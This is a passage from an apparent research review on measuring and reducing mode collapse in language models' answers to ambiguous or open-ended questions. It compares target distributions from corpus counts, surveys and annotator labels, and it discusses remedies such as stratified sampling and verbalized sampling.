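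The fire-triangle target is hard to distinguish from equal weights. If each mention were a random draw from an equal three-way split, counts at least as uneven as 31, 32 and 25 would occur about 60% of the time. The Frozen counts are much too uneven to be explained by random draws from an equal split.

One passage can also count towards several answers. A sentence that lists heat, fuel and oxygen adds one to each count, so lists make the target's weights more equal. The Frozen counts could come from 279 passages that each support one answer, or from 188 passages that all support Elsa, 91 of which also support Anna. The target would be the same in both cases, even though Anna would never appear without Elsa in the second.

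The examples that Tomov and colleagues print show that a count can also depend on facts unrelated to the question. One question asks who received the Bharat Ratna, India's highest civilian award, when it was first awarded. For C. Rajagopalachari, the checking model rejected a list of a college's notable students that mentions his award but not when he received it. It accepted a passage from the article on Rajaji National Park, which says that the park is named after him and that he was one of the first recipients. Both decisions seem right, but the accepted passage exists only because a park bears his name. Another first recipient without such a park would have one fewer mention.

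The model appears to have wrongly accepted at least one passage. For the cast of the television series *The Big Valley*, it accepted a passage about the comedy film *Airplane!*. The printed excerpt mentions Barbara Stanwyck only in a joke and doesn't say that she was in the series. Tomov and colleagues don't give an error rate for this step, so it is hard to know how much such mistakes matter.

### Agreement between corpora

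To check the Wikipedia counts, Tomov and colleagues repeated the count on two larger collections of training text. In RedPajama-V1, an open imitation of the data Meta used to train its early Llama models, they counted how often the keyword and the answer occur within 100 tokens of each other. In the Pile, they used software that recognises people, places and other entities, and counted how often an entity from the question occurs together with one from the answer. They skipped the fourth step for both collections because they didn't have adequate access to the passages.

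| | Wikipedia | RedPajama | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, MAQA\* | 468 | 470 | 120 |
| Questions, AmbigQA\* | 2,553 | 2,331 | 861 |
| Mean count, MAQA\* | 115 | 143,067 | 46,282 |
| Mean count, AmbigQA\* | 56 | 1,220,813 | 19,882 |
| Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence from Wikipedia, MAQA\* | – | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence from Wikipedia, AmbigQA\* | – | 0.07 | 0.09 |

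RedPajama and the Pile differed by 0.07 on MAQA\* and 0.10 on AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues call the divergences negligible in most cases and conclude that the counts are of good quality.

These averages represent larger differences than they appear to, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 and, with only two answers, even a large change in the probabilities produces a small number. Swapping the Frozen probabilities, so that Anna gets 0.67 and Elsa 0.33, gives a divergence of 0.06, which is less than the average between Wikipedia and RedPajama on AmbigQA\*. Replacing the Frozen target with an equal split gives 0.015.

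This probably makes the typical question look worse than it is, because most divergences are near zero and a few are large. Still, comparing the corpora only with each other leaves out a useful baseline, an equal split. If the Wikipedia target for a question is no closer to the RedPajama target than to that split, the counts have added little.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the counts are reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives a similar result, and not that they measure what the researcher wants to know, which is validity. The counts from all three corpora measure how often text mentions an answer. If writers mention a film's London premiere much more often than moviegoers ask about it, all three corpora could give the same target and still misrepresent what moviegoers want. The corpora also aren't fully independent, because RedPajama and the Pile both include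 Wikipedia.

The source of the probabilities is easy to overlook because they are called p\* wherever they come from. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) defines p\* as the distribution that infinitely many competent annotators would produce, citing Tomov and colleagues, and uses MAQA\* as one of its benchmarks. Its abstract distinguishes annotator-derived from corpus-derived ambiguity, but a figure caption calls the entropy of the MAQA\* targets "annotator entropy", although no annotator supplied those probabilities.

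Tomov and colleagues also cite as evidence for their targets that models had a lower KL divergence on questions whose answers occur more often in Wikipedia. This would happen if models learn the proportions in text, but a simpler explanation is that models are more likely to know well-documented facts at all. A model that knows every valid answer will usually score better than one that knows none, whatever the target.

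### Low counts

A target of 0.67 and 0.33 could come from 188 and 91 mentions or from two and one. To allow for this, Tomov and colleagues replaced the single target with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible targets. Its parameters are

αᵢ = 1 + γnᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of mentions of answer i, and γ sets how much weight each mention carries. The average probability of an answer is its αᵢ divided by the sum of all the α values.

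With γ = 1, two mentions of one answer and one of another give α values of 3 and 2. The average target is 0.60 and 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the true split is very uncertain. The Frozen counts give α values of 189 and 92, with an average target of 0.67 and 0.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.03.

Tomov and colleagues then averaged the KL divergence over all the possible targets and repeated their tests of uncertainty scores with γ between 1 and 100. They included the larger values because low counts otherwise leave the possible targets so spread out that they have little connection with the model's answers. But with γ = 100, three mentions count as 300, which removes most of the doubt the method was supposed to represent. With γ = 1, which leaves the counts unchanged, the uncertainty scores performed slightly worse than they did with the fixed target. The study's main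 conclusion, that such scores work poorly on ambiguous questions, therefore doesn't depend on exact counts.

The conclusion also held with targets from RedPajama or the Pile instead of Wikipedia. Both tests address errors in counting mentions, but not whether mentions were the right thing to count.

### Frequent mention and correct proportion

Tomov and colleagues introduce their subject with the question "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" Metformin and sulfonylureas are both valid answers, and the paper's method gives metformin the higher probability if text links it with the disease more often. But the right drug depends on the patient, and a drug might be mentioned often because it is old, cheap or controversial.

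The prompt for extracting keywords includes a similar question, about the legal age of marriage in the United States, with 18, 19 and 21 as the listed answers. Each is right only in some states. The fact that Wikipedia mentions 18 more often doesn't help someone who lives where the age is 21.

Tomov and colleagues base the target distribution on frequency. They argue that an ideal model trained on unlimited text would converge to the distribution of that text, so the target must be something a model could learn from text alone. They also cite earlier findings that models do better on facts that occur more often, and that the probabilities models give to factual answers correlate with how often those facts occur. They only count answers that the original datasets list as valid, so they don't use frequency to judge whether an answer is true.

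This defence is reasonable for testing whether a model has learned the proportions in its training text, but it doesn't explain why a model ought to reproduce them. The correlation between counts and model probabilities describes what models tend to do, so using it to justify the target comes close to grading models against their own typical behaviour.

Mistakes in the original answer lists, such as those that Tang and colleagues corrected in AmbigQA, also carry over into the target. If a list omits a valid answer, that answer's target probability is zero, and the scoring counts it as wrong when a model gives it. The targets for the remaining answers are then too high because those answers share all the probability.

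### Do models converge to these frequencies?

Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach their Wikipedia frequencies as training data grows. There is also reason to doubt that they would, because a model trained to predict text learns what usually follows a given piece of text. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the relevant frequency is how often people write Elsa or Anna after a question like that, which could be quite different from how often the two names appear in encyclopedia passages about the film. Even a model that perfectly matched the distribution of its training text could therefore have a KL divergence well above zero from the AmbigQA\* target.

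Some evidence suggests that real models' output is also less varied than their training text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied three families of models whose training data is public. They took openings of three to five tokens from the data and compared each model's next few tokens with those in the original text. They measured variety as an effective number of distinct continuations, after allowing for the variety of the openings.

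| Model | Training text | Model, sampled from its full distribution | Model, always choosing the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

Even when Wu and Farnia sampled from the full distribution, the models' continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the text. This counts against assuming that existing models already reproduce the proportions in a corpus. But the gap is fairly small, and it concerns fragments of two to four tokens, not answers to questions. It also doesn't refute a claim about unlimited data, because these models had finite data.

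The gap is much larger for chat models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or vegetables, and to pick a word with no category given. For only 14 of these 96 prompts was the models' most common answer also the one that appears most often in ordinary text. For instance, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers to "Name a vegetable." The top answer's share averaged 63%, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

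Parikh counted how often a word occurs anywhere, whereas Tomov and colleagues counted passages that state a fact, so a better count might predict the answers more accurately. Nearly all of the 105 models had further training after learning to predict text, so the results are weak evidence of what a base model would converge to. They do show that corpus frequency poorly describes the models people use.

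### Questions that the method leaves out

Tomov and colleagues drop any question that has an answer with a count of zero, which they say reduces potential biases. A count of zero could just mean that the search failed, perhaps because Wikipedia uses a different name for the answer. Keeping the question would then give a valid answer a target probability of zero.

However, dropping these questions also biases the datasets toward questions whose answers are all documented in Wikipedia at least once. On ElephantBench, whether a model gave both accounts of a disputed fact depended mainly on how often the rarer account appeared in web text. Models therefore probably leave out the most on questions with very rare answers, and many of these questions can't appear in MAQA\* or AmbigQA\*. Adding one to every count, as the Dirichlet method does, would have kept these questions in, though with very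 uncertain targets.

AmbigQA\* also includes many questions for which one answer has nearly all the mentions. A model that always gives that answer has a forward KL near zero, so an average over the dataset can understate collapse. Reporting scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy targets would avoid this.

### Ambiguity that a clarification would resolve

Tomov and colleagues say they study ambiguity that nobody can resolve, and they set aside questions with missing details, which a clarification would settle. They write that MAQA is the only dataset they know of whose ambiguity more precise wording can't remove. This implies that AmbigQA\*, which supplies about 85% of their questions, doesn't really fit their definition. If someone asks when a Harry Potter film came out, adding "in cinemas" leaves one correct answer. The entropy of such a target is reducible, and the best response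 might be to ask what the person meant.

The rewording in the first step could partly answer this objection. "What is one date on which the film came out?" has a single reading, under which both dates are correct. But it is no longer the question someone typed into Google. A person who asked it also wouldn't care which date they got, which weakens the case for preferring the more frequent one. The rewording also seems inconsistent. One printed example, "Who was the recipient of the Bharat Ratna award when it was first awarded?", still sounds as if it has one answer.

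AmbigQA\* is therefore best for testing whether a model's answers resemble the balance of mentions in Wikipedia. It provides weaker evidence of how a model should respond to someone who asks an unclear question.

### How often people give each answer

Another way to get a target is to ask many people the same question and count their answers. This suits questions about everyday life, which an encyclopedia may not cover. Cheng and colleagues give the example of why someone boiled water. Most people might say it was for cooking or tea, but where clean water is scarce, more might say it was to kill germs.

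A program generated 228,170 possible questions by looking for details missing from short sentences about daily life, and 101 of these were drawn for the dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 100 answers to each question and were paid 15 cents per answer. Wrong answers were discarded, equivalent answers were grouped, and each group's share of the remaining answers was calculated.

The number of people needed depends on how many groups there are. The statistical bound behind their choice of 100 has the form

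P(KL(g||f) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−nε) × C

where f is the true distribution, g is the distribution in the sample, n is the number of people, and C is a factor that grows with the number of groups. Their assumption of at most eight groups came from sorting the answers to 50 questions by hand. For a later check, however, they asked two experts to sort the answers into eight to ten groups. The guarantee is weaker for any question that really has ten.

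Their ε of 0.2 is also quite loose, since Model C in the previous section had a KL divergence of 0.22 and gave a wrong answer a fifth of the time. But the typical error in the human distribution is much smaller than the bound allows. By a standard approximation, it is (k − 1)/2n for k groups and n people, or about 0.035 for eight groups and 100 people. Halving this error takes twice as many people. With only ten people and four groups, the error would be about 0.15, which is large enough to make two fairly good models hard to tell apart.

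Surveying more people doesn't make a sample more representative if they all come from the same narrow group. All of Cheng and colleagues' respondents were English speakers in the United States, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Parikh's comparison of language models with older surveys shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In those surveys, mostly of American undergraduates around 2004, 66% of people asked to list countries named the United States first. The language models named it twice in 820 answers and preferred countries such as Japan, France and Canada. A model that matched the surveys would answer "the United States" about two thirds of the time, wherever its users lived. It would score very well against a target based on them, but few people would consider it a better model for that reason.

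A target based on people's answers can also contain mistakes. In the same surveys, 11% of people named the tomato first when listing vegetables, while the models almost never did. The tomato is botanically a fruit, so whether the models left out a valid answer or a wrong one depends on how "vegetable" is defined. Cheng and colleagues had to make similar decisions when they discarded answers as wrong. Even when the target comes from people's answers, someone still has to judge which ones are valid.

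### Disagreement between annotators

Some researchers take their target distribution from the labels of annotators who disagree about the same item. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) uses labels for pairs of sentences. For one pair, people decided whether "She was so happy she couldn't stop smiling" follows from "She smiled back", contradicts it, or does neither. One of the paper's datasets has 100 labels per pair and another has 50.

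When other researchers collected the 100 labels per pair, the majority choice differed from the original dataset's label for 22% of the pairs. In a target based on a handful of annotators, the most common answer can therefore be wrong, as well as the proportions.

Lee, An and Thorne tested models from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one result shows how a target based on human disagreement can mislead. On the 100 most disputed items, Stable Vicuna came closest to the human distribution, although it had the lowest accuracy on most of the full datasets. Lee, An and Thorne consider this a coincidence. When people are almost evenly divided, the target is close to an equal split, so a model that spreads its answers because it doesn't understand the question can match it well.

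The target distribution also depends on how researchers combine the annotators' answers. In the picture questions that Lan and colleagues used, people also rated their confidence in their answers as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Lan and colleagues converted these ratings into scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.01, and averaged the scores of people who gave the same answer. In a simplified example with four people, two answered "blue and gray", with scores of 1 and 0.5, one answered "blue" with a score of 1, and one gave a third answer, also with a score of 1. "Blue and gray" therefore averaged 0.75, lower than the other two answers, even though more people gave it.

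| Answer | Share of people | Share of average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and gray | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| The fourth person's answer | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Both targets use the same responses, but counting people ranks "blue and gray" first, while averaging their confidence ranks it last. The average ignores how many people gave an answer, so one confident person can outweigh several who are less sure. The model in the example gave "blue and gray" a probability of 0.72, which is 0.22 above the first target and 0.45 above the second.

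Lan and colleagues tested two models, BEiT3 and LXMERT. BEiT3 was much more accurate (84% versus 67%), but its total variation distance from the confidence-based targets was only slightly smaller (0.44 versus 0.45). The comparison is rough because the models had different test questions, but it shows that a model can get much better at giving an acceptable answer without matching the spread of human answers much better.

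### Equal weights

Giving each valid answer the same probability requires only a list of the answers. This is easiest to justify when the request implies equal chances, as with rolling a fair die. A model that rolls a six half the time has failed to do what the user asked. Some requests state unequal chances, such as 70% A and 30% B. *Sample What You Say* (2026) studies targets stated in the prompt, and points out that making a model's answers more diverse isn't enough if the user asked for a specific distribution.

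Researchers can also avoid the dispute over p\* by creating the data themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses two artificial languages with known true distributions. A mismatch between a model's output and the target then can't be due to errors in the target, but such a test doesn't show what the right distribution would be for an ordinary question.

The case is less clear for a request such as "Name a US state". If the person asking doesn't care which state they get, no answer is better than another, so unequal weights would need a justification. But that person would also be satisfied if the model always answered "Ohio", and someone who asks only once gains nothing when other users get different answers.

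Varying the answer helps when the same person asks repeatedly or when many people ask. If a model always recommends the same restaurant, baby name or research topic, each user may be satisfied while the overall result is bad. Equal weights make sense if the aim is to spread choices, but they may go too far, because giving every restaurant in a city the same chance would ignore that some are better.

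*Why Don't You Know?* suggests a simpler approach for users who don't mind which valid answer they get. It treats variation among valid answers as harmless and only wrong answers as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. This requires a set of valid answers but no target distribution. It can't detect collapse, since a model that always says Elsa passes, but that is arguably the right result for a user who wants any one princess.

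Equal weights are hard to defend when a question has several readings and the person means one of them. The premiere and the cinema release of the Harry Potter film would each get 0.5, although most people presumably want the cinema date. A model that usually gives the more useful answer would score worse than one that chooses at random. Adding obscure readings worsens the problem by taking probability away from the reading people usually mean.

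The weights also depend on how finely the list divides the answers. For the question about ZZ Top's "Legs" video, Wendy Frazier has a weight of 0.50 in AmbigQA's original list of two entries but 0.25 in the corrected list of four. For a model that always names Frazier, this edit raises the total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.75. A similar problem arises if one list has "Rome" and "Italy" as separate answers and another merges them.

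Equal weights are therefore easiest to justify when a request has one reading, its answers are clearly separate, and the user has no preference among them. Requests for a US state or a number on a die meet these conditions, but many AmbigQA questions don't.

### What the person asking meant

For a question with several readings, the most relevant target would often be the share of askers who mean each one. This target describes well what users want, but a model that can give only one answer should usually give the most likely one. If 95% of people who ask for a film's release date want the cinema date, the model should arguably always give that date, rather than 95% of the time, because that would satisfy the most people. This doesn't apply if the model can list both dates or ask which one the user means.

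The most direct way to measure intent is to show people the disambiguated rewrites right after they type a question and let them choose the one they meant. Asking annotators to guess is cheaper, but they may favour readings they found interesting or had to search for. Follow-up messages in real conversations could also help, although people who get the wrong answer don't always complain.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) constructs user intent instead of measuring it. It turns 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 test cases, using the dataset's rewrites of the questions to define what each user wants. A model succeeds if it reaches the answer that fits that user, either by making assumptions or by asking questions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 65% of the cases and GPT-5.4 in 63%.

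Using each rewrite of the question as a test case is a sensible way to test how well a model handles different users, but it doesn't show how common those users are. A reading that almost nobody has in mind counts as much as the obvious one, so a model that makes the usual assumption could do better with real users than its score suggests.

A language model can also estimate how likely each reading is. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* does this for questions about short stories after researchers deleted relevant sentences from them. A model proposes up to four possibilities for the missing fact, sometimes adds an "other" category, and gives each a probability. For AmbigQA, the same study asks a model for five separate clarifications of each question, so readings the model generates more readily are likely to appear more often.

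These estimates are easy to get and may often be sensible. But a model that gives one reading too often when it answers may also overestimate how many people mean it. A target based on that estimate would hide the collapse that the comparison is supposed to detect. Asking real users about even a few hundred questions would show how far such estimates can be trusted.

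## Repeated sampling: how models spread their answers

The choice of target matters less when a model gives the same answer nearly every time. In 2024, Wong and colleagues found that GPT-4 put 87% of its probability on California when asked to name a US state. That distribution is far from equal weights and from how often text mentions each state, and probably far from what most surveys would find. Repeated sampling measures this kind of collapse by counting how often the model gives each answer.

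### CoverageQA

Wong and colleagues built the CoverageQA benchmark from requests of this kind. Its 105 questions have 28.7 valid answers on average, whereas most AmbigQA questions have fewer than four. A program searched Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, for combinations of properties that a few dozen items share, such as being a country, lying in Europe and using the euro. GPT-4 then turned each combination into a question. The researchers chose ten of the questions by hand, and 75 of the other 95 are about geography.

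The target distribution gives every valid answer the same probability. Wong and colleagues could calculate exact probabilities for four of Meta's Llama 3 models, so they scored those models by the KL divergence between their answer distributions and the target. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they took 100 samples per question and measured recall.

On the Wikidata questions, the Llama models had average KLs between 2.60 and 3.28. This is presumably forward KL, since reverse KL would be infinite for these models. With equal weights, forward KL is the average, over the valid answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of fair share to actual probability. Llama 3.1 70B's score of 2.78 therefore means a typical valid answer had about a sixteenth of its fair share.

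### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, but a model can still miss valid ones. Wong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt "Name one Great Lake in the United States." Even at a temperature of 1.5, it named Lake Huron once in 100 samples and never named Lake Ontario. Its answers heavily favored Lake Erie.

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely reply more likely, including the wrong ones, and far more replies are wrong than right. In the invented example below, each reply is a single token. At temperature 1, the model gives California 87% of the time, and 100,000 nonsense tokens share 0.1% of the probability.

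| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 87% | 51% |
| Texas | 12% | 14% |
| The other 48 states together | 0.9% | 9% |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 26% |

California still accounts for half of the replies, and the model now produces nonsense nearly three times as often as it names one of the 48 neglected states.

Some models put so much probability on one answer that no available temperature setting would spread their answers enough. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it gave A more than a million times the probability of B. Producing the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

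### Sampling from subgroups

Wong and colleagues proposed a different remedy, SimpleStrat, which divides the answers into groups and picks a group at random:

1. The model suggests true-or-false properties that would split the valid answers roughly in half, as in a game of twenty questions. For US states, one is lying east of the Mississippi.
2. The model estimates what share of the answers has each property, and keeps at most three properties.
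3. A program randomly picks a combination, such as "east of the Mississippi and south of the Missouri Compromise line", with a probability based on those estimates. It adds the combination to the prompt, and the model gives one answer.

The randomness now comes partly from the program. A model that always answers California can't give that answer when the prompt specifies an eastern state, so SimpleStrat produces some variety even at temperature 0. In the Great Lakes example, GPT-4o named all five lakes.

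The gains on the full benchmark were smaller. GPT-4o's recall rose by up to 0.05 on the Wikidata questions and by about 0.2 on the ten hand-picked ones. For the Llama models, KL fell by an average of 0.36 on the Wikidata questions and 1.14 on the hand-picked ones. Llama 3.1 70B's KL on the Wikidata questions fell from 2.78 to 2.38, so a typical valid answer rose from about a sixteenth of its fair share to about an eleventh.

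One likely reason is that the model can still repeat a single answer within each group. Three properties make at most eight groups, so a model with one fixed answer per group would name at most eight of the fifty states. These models are now two years old, and the benchmark's design is more useful today than its scores.

### Instruct models collapse more than base models

The Llama models in the CoverageQA experiments were all instruct models. Tomov and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of several models on MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, whose target distributions come from counts of Wikipedia passages. The entropy of the instruct models' answers fell to zero on most questions, including many whose targets were well spread out. Their average KL divergence from the target was also substantially higher than the base models'.

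Default sampling settings can differ between the base and instruct versions, which could explain some of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because Ansari read the probabilities directly in a study of random numbers and found the same pattern in all 15 pairs of models.

Larger models came closer to the target, although their answers were less spread out. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, average entropy fell substantially with size, and so did KL. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often don't know the answer and guess, which produces high entropy and a poor match. With their fill-in value of 0.01, a model that gives only wrong answers to the Frozen question has a KL of 3.97, however varied those answers are, while one that always says Elsa has a KL of 0.89.

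Wong and colleagues found the opposite on CoverageQA, where both 70-billion-parameter Llama models had a higher KL than the 8-billion-parameter models of the same generation. The two results may be compatible. Most models can name valid answers to questions about US states or euro countries, so extra size adds little knowledge and the score mostly reflects collapse. On AmbigQA\*, there are more wrong answers for a larger model to eliminate. The studies also used different model families and targets, so this explanation is only a guess.

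Jang and colleagues traced the collapse through the training of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. They stated five target distributions in the prompt, such as a fair coin or an equal chance of each number from 1 to 5, and measured how much probability the model misplaced.

| Training stage | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|
| Base model | 24% |
| After training on example answers | 32% |
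| After training on preferences between answers | 41% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 44% |

Extra training doesn't seem harmful in itself. Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model trained on a lot of additional text without instructions, misplaced 17%, compared with 20% for the original base model and 54% for the instruct version.

### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the collapse to the preferences of the people who rate answers during training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters favour typical wording, training will reward it even when a less typical answer is just as good.

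The argument starts with a formula for the reward that a response y receives:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_base(y)

Here r_true is the response's real quality, π_base(y) is its probability under the base model (a stand-in for familiarity), and α is the strength of the raters' bias. The formula also has a noise term that doesn't affect the result. Training usually maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The resulting model is:

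π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally good, the quality terms cancel and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose the base model gives Elsa with probability 0.67 and Anna with probability 0.33. If γ is 5, the trained model gives Elsa with probability 0.97. If the base model gave each answer with probability 0.50, training would leave the split unchanged.

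To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This supports the idea of a bias, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and raters may have preferred the more probable one because it was clearer.

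The bias can't easily explain the whole collapse, because much of it happens before models learn from such ratings. In the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments on poems, the diversity score of a 70-billion-parameter model was 45% for the base version, 21% after training on example answers and 11% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training. Jang and colleagues also found severe collapse in a Mistral model whose developers describe training on example answers but no preference training. People or models that write example answers may favour familiar text too, so the same bias could perhaps contribute at that stage.

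### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A program can then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers.

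The test used 40 questions, ten of them from CoverageQA, each with at least 20 valid answers. Every method produced 100 answers per question, and the target came from word counts in RedPajama, an open web dataset. The table gives averages over eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Prompt | Recall | KL from corpus counts | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
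| One answer per call | 0.10 | 14.43 | 1.00 |
| List of 20 | 0.64 | 4.27 | 0.96 |
| List of 20 with probabilities | 0.67 | 3.50 | 0.96 |
| The same, continued over several turns | 0.71 | 3.22 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement in recall comes from asking for a list, since adding probabilities raised recall by only 0.03. Models also tend not to repeat themselves within a list, so even a badly collapsed model will normally give many different answers when asked for 20. The differences look larger than they are in the KL column, because a score of 14 is possible only if the researchers assigned a tiny probability to answers that never appeared.

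The probabilities matter more if the goal is to match a target that weights answers unequally. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list all the US states with a probability for each, averaged the probabilities over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama.

| Prompt for Claude 4 Sonnet | KL from corpus counts | KL from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
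| Plain list of states | 0.44 | 0 |
| States with probabilities | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The plain list names each state once, so it matches equal weights exactly. The stated probabilities are much closer to the corpus counts than the list is, and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same result (0.13). Which prompt is better depends on whether the target is equal weights or the corpus counts. The corpus counts are too high for some states, because a search for "Washington" or "Georgia" also finds mentions of the president, the capital and the country.

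The score of 0.12 also describes the probabilities the model wrote down, not how often it would name each state if asked for one.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues measured that difference in July 2026. For each of their five stated targets, they called GPT-4o 200 times and asked for one outcome per call. They tried eight versions of the prompt, including some that described the model's bias, some that gave 20 examples in the right proportions, and some that gave a procedure to follow. Even with the best version, GPT-4o misplaced 43% of the probability on average. When they instead asked it to describe the distribution, either as a list of example outcomes or as a set of probabilities, it misplaced only 3% in each case.

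One of the failed prompts shows why a better procedure doesn't help. With this prompt, GPT-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For a target of 70% A and 30% B, any number below 0.7 means A. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but it picked only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

The same gap appears in newer models. The table gives the probability misplaced by each model, averaged over the five targets.

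| Model | One outcome per call | List of 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 spread its answers noticeably better than GPT-4o. Its most common answer for a number between 1 and 100 was 73, which it gave 11% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls.

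GPT-4o put the outcomes in almost the same order in every list, and for a fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. It was constructing a list with the right proportions, so the near-perfect lists don't show that the models can draw random outcomes when they draw several at once. When Jang and colleagues asked for a "list" of one outcome, the collapse fully returned.

On the opinion-survey questions, GPT-4o couldn't copy the target from the prompt. Even on the 25 questions where its descriptions were worst, they misplaced 34% of the probability, compared with 49% for its pooled answers in the personas of different respondents. The descriptions were therefore more accurate not only because GPT-4o knew the results of some surveys well.

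### Varying the wording

Some uses require a separate answer from each call, such as a simulation in which every persona responds individually. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of persona and question they tested. They address this by varying the prompt from call to call. A program randomly chooses one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three ways to present the persona.

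This reduced the misplaced probability from 46% to 36%, a relative reduction of 21%, without any extra calls. In a smaller test on 13 questions, changing only the order or only the phrasing gave more than half of the improvement, and changing how the persona was presented added almost nothing. Random changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words gave about 13% of the improvement.

After the change, the differences between Democratic and Republican personas matched the real survey differences more closely (a correlation of 0.68, up from 0.57), so the new variety isn't just noise. But the pooled answers were still much less accurate than GPT-4o's single-call descriptions, which misplaced 22%.

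Open questions have no answer options to reorder, so they can only be paraphrased. Jang and colleagues tried ten paraphrases each of five such questions, including what job the respondent has and which US city they live in. Across four small models, this raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98, roughly the increase from two equally likely answers to five. They had no target for these questions, so the result shows that the answers became more varied, not that they matched a target better. Paraphrasing is also riskier for a question with several readings, because a new wording can favour one of them.

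### Collapse on coding tasks

Programmers also give models requests with several readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, July 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. It used three altered versions of the 378 task descriptions: one ambiguous, one with missing requirements and one with contradictory requirements. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all of the benchmark's test inputs.

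All ten programs behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With 25 programs per task, the range was 24% to 62%. The models often settled on a reading that the task's author didn't intend. On 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten programs behaved the same way and failed the tests, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks.

One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest whole number. It's harsh to call this a mistake, because nothing in the description rules out Claude's reading. The same is true of many altered tasks, which the researchers took from a source that had deliberately removed the deciding detail. Claude's consistency is more worrying, because a user who compares ten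 identical programs gets no hint that the request was unclear.

Ten samples can easily miss a program that the model writes only occasionally. Collapse falls when the number of samples rises from ten to 25, which suggests that there are many such programs.

### Current models

The widest recent survey is Parikh's one-word census, which was updated in October 2026 and includes GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. He asked each model every question eight times at temperature 1. For 28 of the 96 questions, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick a word.

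These percentages pool all the models, so they mainly measure whether models agree with one another. Very high shares also indicate how individual models behave, because a pooled share of 95% means that the average model says "oak" about 95% of the time. A share of 46% is harder to interpret, because nearly half of the models might always say "serendipity", or all of them might say it about half the time.

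Some models choose different answers from the rest but are just as repetitive. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight of its replies, whereas the usual choices are cheddar and apple. On average, its eight replies to a question contained fewer than two different answers.

When Parikh removed the one-word limit, "oak" still came first in 95% of replies, so the limit isn't the cause of the collapse. It does affect the answers to some questions. The models usually named Picasso when asked for a painter in one word, but without the limit they more often began with Vincent van Gogh.

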